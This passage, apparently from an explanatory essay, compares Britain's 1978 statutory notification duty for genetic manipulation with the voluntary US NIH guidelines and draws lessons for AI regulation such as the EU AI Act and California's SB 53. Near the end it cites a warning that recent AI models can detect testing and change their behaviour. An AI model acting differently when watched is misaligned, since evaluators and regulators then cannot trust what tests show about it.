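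Researchers had to estimate three probabilities. The access factor was the chance that escaped organisms would get into a person's body. The expression factor was the chance that the foreign gene would make its protein there, and the damage factor was the chance that the protein would do harm. Harm required all three events, so the estimates were multiplied. For example, invented factors of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a thousand give a combined risk of one in a trillion. The laboratory's safety committee supplied rough orders of magnitude, a technical panel checked them, and GMAG then set the containment.

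The figures were often little more than informed guesses. When *Nature* compared different people's scores for the same experiments, it found that the estimates varied widely but the rankings were much the same. That made the scheme more useful for comparing experiments than for measuring danger. The scheme also changed who faced the strictest precautions. A university researcher who only wanted copies of a gene to study could usually move to a lower category, because the gene was unlikely to make any protein. Companies gained less because they usually wanted the protein.

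GMAG at first tried the new method alongside the old one. The revised NIH guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, lowering containment for most experiments and exempting some completely. By the spring of 1979, GMAG's new method was bringing British precautions closer to the American ones for much ordinary research. Scientists in each country used the other's rules to argue for relaxing their own. Sir John Kendrew, a British Nobel laureate, said that Americans at a conference in Kent that April were "almost trying to steam roller us" into sweeping the regulations away.

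The duty to notify survived these changes because the 1978 Regulations did not specify containment levels. British officials could therefore decide that an experiment needed only an ordinary laboratory and still know where it was taking place. In the United States, officials knew less about the research as the precautions were relaxed. From November 1980, researchers no longer had to register about 97 per cent of permitted experiments with the federal government.

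### Comparing the results

British law covered industry better than the American scheme did. It applied to every company from its first experiment, while the American scheme covered only companies that chose to join. Some laboratories in either country may not have reported their experiments, but a British company that failed to report was breaking the law.

Surprisingly, the US guidelines were at first slower to change than the British advice. Fredrickson had chosen guidelines over regulations for flexibility, yet he described them as "practically frozen" for the thirty months before the first revision. The NIH had not included a procedure for changing them, and it had to deal with public hearings, two lawsuits and an environmental impact statement. GMAG, by contrast, could adjust its advice case by case. The American system became quicker after 1979, when the NIH began revising the guidelines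 about every three months.

The American process was more open than the British one. The RAC debated most matters in public, and the NIH published its correspondence and transcripts in volumes held by about 600 libraries. Anyone could propose a change to the revised guidelines and speak about it at a meeting. GMAG met in private, but it gave trade unionists and public-interest members a part in decisions from early on, while scientists wrote the first American guidelines almost by themselves.

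Industry complained most about cost and delay. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry said that having to disclose plans put British workers at a "grave disadvantage" against foreign competitors, and wanted the HSE to take over GMAG's technical role. Yet both the association and the chemical company ICI acknowledged that GMAG replied to their proposals quickly. American scientists, too, complained that their own country's rules held them back. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow returned from a meeting in Milan in 1978 and told the NIH that its restrictions made it impossible for American biologists to keep pace with Europe.

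The best evidence of competitive harm comes from the United States. Two European groups gained about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the NIH guidelines prohibited the work, and some drug companies lost time because they had to build better laboratories. Strict precautions caused these delays, although no federal law compelled the companies to take them. British industry complained about the duty to disclose, but its own remarks about GMAG's speed suggest that the harm was modest.

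Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists around the world had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones over ten years without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. Neither country had a known public-health disaster from the work. This record cannot show that the voluntary approach protected the public as well as the law did, because if the organisms were almost all harmless, there would have been no disaster under either system, or even with no rules at all. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer had warned the NIH in 1976 that if nothing went wrong, the credit would belong "far more to good fortune than to human wisdom".

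The record is equally weak evidence that British law prevented any harm. Laboratories in both countries used similar containment, and American companies behaved as they did partly because they feared legislation. A fair test of the two systems would need a careless laboratory working with a dangerous organism, and no such case is known from genetic manipulation in either country. The smallpox death in Birmingham came closer, but the work there did not fall under the genetic manipulation rules. The observable differences were administrative. British officials had legal access to every laboratory and an inspector's report on the riskier ones, so they would have been better placed to act if the early fears had proved correct.

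## How is this history used in the debate over AI safety rules?

Writers on AI rarely contrast Britain's 1978 law with the voluntary side of the American guidelines. They usually use the Asilomar conference to represent the whole episode. Quartz's 2023 article *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* comes closer than most, since it mentions that a British committee on genetic modification advises the HSE. That committee grew out of the one that replaced GMAG, but the article does not mention the duty to notify. Because the Asilomar recommendations bound nobody, a reader who knows only about the conference could easily conclude that scientists controlled the risks of genetic manipulation without any law.

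### Asilomar as a precedent

Grace (2015) compared recombinant DNA and AI in detail in *The Asilomar Conference*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Grace found that both posed new risks that were hard to assess and that people could not safely learn about by trial and error. But eminent biologists had led the calls for caution, whereas AI researchers in 2015 seldom did. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could already do, not about dangers fifteen or more years away. The contrast between the researchers has since faded. In 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks.

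Grace correctly says that the NIH made its guidelines a condition of funding and that others followed them by choice. But some of Grace's claims about compliance are too confident. Grace writes that everyone observed the 1974 pause, although *Nature* reported that some scientists had already begun work. Grace also says that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most academic organisations did. This may be true, but the NIH inspected so few laboratories of either kind that it is hard to know.

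*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer suggests that genetic engineering is a useful model for AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, because governments would struggle to control such AI directly and would have to rely on norms shared among researchers. He thinks the 1974 pause worked because a small community agreed about the risks. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models had no such agreement behind it, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

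Vermeer's history leaves out the grant condition and the companies it did not cover. He also lists private leadership as a feature that genetic engineering and AI share. That comparison fits today's gene-editing industry better than the 1970s, when, as Quartz points out, most of the scientists worked in public institutions.

Other authors use Asilomar to support regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the idea that countries must drop safety rules to win an AI race, and cites the conference as evidence that risky research can go ahead under careful controls. The example supports that point but doesn't show whether the controls need to be law.

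Critics of the Asilomar model object that it lets people write the rules for their own work. Stilgoe (2023), a professor of science and technology studies in London, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's verdict that the scientists' efforts were "commendable, but…inadequate" because they were making public policy in private. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, make a similar complaint about a 2017 conference at Asilomar, where invited AI experts agreed on 23 voluntary principles. They argue that such meetings let developers set the terms of public debate and so strengthen industry's control. They also note that when many of the original organisers met again in 2000, the participants concluded that the model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts.

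GMAG partly answered this objection, since its members included trade unionists and public-interest representatives as well as scientists. Yet Stilgoe, who was advising Britain on how to run an AI summit, took his historical example from California. Writers who want a statutory model sometimes look to Australia instead. The University of Western Australia's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* recommends copying the country's gene technology regulator, which has a single mission and is advised by one committee on technical matters and another on ethics and community views.

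### What binds AI companies in December 2026

AI companies now work under both laws and promises. The table shows whom each one binds, what it requires and what happens to a company that does not comply.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU | Notice to the European Commission; risk assessment; reports of serious incidents | Fines |
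| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most powerful models | A published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents to the state | Civil penalties |
| Paris Call | Countries and companies that signed | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
| A company's own safety policy | That company | Whatever it has promised | Criticism, unless a law makes the promise enforceable |

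The AI Act's notification rule is the closest match to Britain's 1978 duty, although people writing about AI hardly ever make the comparison. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission. As in Britain, the company does not have to wait for permission. But a British laboratory had to give notice before it began, whereas an AI company has two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. The Act also imposes its own safety duties, while the 1978 Regulations left precautions to GMAG's advice and the general duties of the 1974 Act.

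California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows penalties against a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A developer's promise can therefore acquire legal force, rather as GMAG's advice did through the 1974 Act. But under SB 53 the developer writes the standard itself, and can weaken it later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The law gives no official the power to approve or block a new model.

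Companies do change their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a public statement criticising the company later cited that decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

Anthropic also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, as did nine other companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and six countries. The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to another November report in The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

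Britain has no statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation. Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and in December 2025 The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for such regulation. Britain had a law on genetic manipulation when the United States relied on companies to volunteer, but with AI it is an American state that has a statute.

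### The argument for law

The argument for mandatory rules is based on a gap in the American NIH guidelines, which did not bind companies that took no federal money. The leading AI developers are mostly private companies, as Quartz and Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* both stress, and they do not depend on research grants. Similar guidelines for AI would therefore not bind the most important developers, whereas a law could bind them whether or not they took public money.

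The argument also needs evidence that companies will not reliably bind themselves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assessed six governance arrangements and judged that the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies had the weakest design. He gave his top rating for accountability to the American system for regulating AI medical devices, under which officials can recall products. Rost made all the ratings himself and presents the patterns he found as hypotheses. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that voluntary commitments are also weak because they depend on political continuity. The Biden administration obtained promises from leading companies in 2023, but a later government may not press companies to keep them.

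Opponents can reply that a government has other ways to influence a private company, such as writing safety conditions into its contracts. But like the patent licences that American officials considered in 1977, such contracts would affect only companies that want what the government is offering. Opponents can also point out that no one has shown that British law prevented any harm, although it had little chance to do so because almost all the organisms were harmless.

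A third objection is that strict rules drive research away, which also worried GMAG. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser answer with the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's 1977 ordinance went beyond the NIH guidelines by creating a local biohazards committee and requiring regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge then became a major centre of biotechnology, nicknamed "Genetown". Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the clear rules and the public trust built during the long local debate. The industry might have flourished there anyway, because Cambridge already had Harvard and MIT, but the ordinance did not prevent its growth.

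### The argument for voluntary commitments

People who want to keep AI rules voluntary also cite American biotechnology companies, which appear to have followed the guidelines although no federal law required them to. They argue that if those companies could behave responsibly under voluntary guidelines, AI companies can too.

However, the biotechnology companies complied while Congress was considering legislation or might return to it. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examined six attempts by scientists or companies to control a dangerous technology themselves. The threat of government action appeared to encourage these attempts, and governments usually turned the resulting rules into formal requirements later. But nuclear scientists faced no threat of regulation in 1939 and 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold research that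 they feared might help Germany build a bomb.

If the threat of legislation mattered in the 1970s, that history supports voluntary commitments only where companies believe a law may follow. AI companies in the US have received mixed signals about whether one will. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but, as Abiri notes, it did not become law. If it had, companies would have had less reason to make voluntary commitments.

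Supporters of voluntary rules also say that guidelines can keep up with science better than legislation can. Grace says the NIH guidelines appealed to scientists partly because they were flexible, and that they were relaxed quickly as the risks subsided. But the guidelines were slow to change at first, while the British law, which required only notification, left GMAG free to adjust its advice from the start. A law can therefore allow some flexibility, at least when it does not spell out the technical precautions.

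Finally, an early law may keep restrictions in place after the fears behind them turn out to be wrong. The Royal Society of Biology's *Regulating revolutions* says that EU law on genetically modified organisms in practice kept new gene-edited crops from appearing, although the science had advanced dramatically. Vermeer's history of encryption describes how the United States treated strong encryption as a munition for about two decades and restricted its export. American software companies lost business, and the weaker "export-grade" versions left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

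These examples count heavily against laws that require approval for each product or ban a technique outright, but less against a duty to notify. If officials decide that a danger was imaginary, they can relax their advice, and companies lose only the time they spend on paperwork. Even so, the British law's definition of genetic manipulation went out of date, and officials had to replace the Regulations after eleven years. An AI law that relies on a computing threshold could become outdated in the same way, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

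### Where AI differs from genetic manipulation

Both arguments assume that AI resembles genetic manipulation closely enough for its lessons to apply. The size of the field is one reason to doubt this. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace and Loke both cite, suspects that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today because there are more researchers and commercial competition is stronger. Loke replies that the group that matters may be only those trying to build AI with general human-level abilities. That group is much smaller, which would make a voluntary agreement easier to reach but also a law easier to enforce. Neither approach would work well if dangerous models became cheap enough for almost anyone to train on ordinary computers.

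Public funding and open publication gave officials in the 1970s two kinds of influence that they largely lack over AI companies. American scientists needed grants, and British officials counted on publication to expose unreported changes to university experiments. Leading AI companies publish much less about how they build their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the training, citing competition and safety. GMAG could handle secrecy as an exception, but an AI regulator would have to treat it as normal and would need staff whom companies trusted with their secrets and the public trusted to be independent.

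Inspection would be harder too. An HSE inspector could see whether a laboratory had an airlock, whereas an AI model is software that people can copy. Vermeer argues that governments control physical things much more easily than information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty based on controlling the specialised chips that developers need. Authorities would track the chips and monitor how companies used them. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². This is far stricter than a duty to notify. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model.

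Inspectors could not learn what a finished model might do by watching the chips. Rost warns that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal data does not solve the problem. GMAG's risk estimates were rough, but they gave the inspectors a containment level to enforce. Notices about AI models would be less useful if officials had no comparable way to decide what precautions to require.

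Britain also had a suitable law ready in the 1970s, the 1974 Act. It still applies to AI companies as employers, but Parliament wrote it to protect people from dangers at work, and many of the harms people fear from AI would happen far from the developer's premises. A general duty to report the training of powerful models would probably need a new Act. American officials concluded in 1977 that regulating recombinant DNA would also need a new law, but Congress never passed one.
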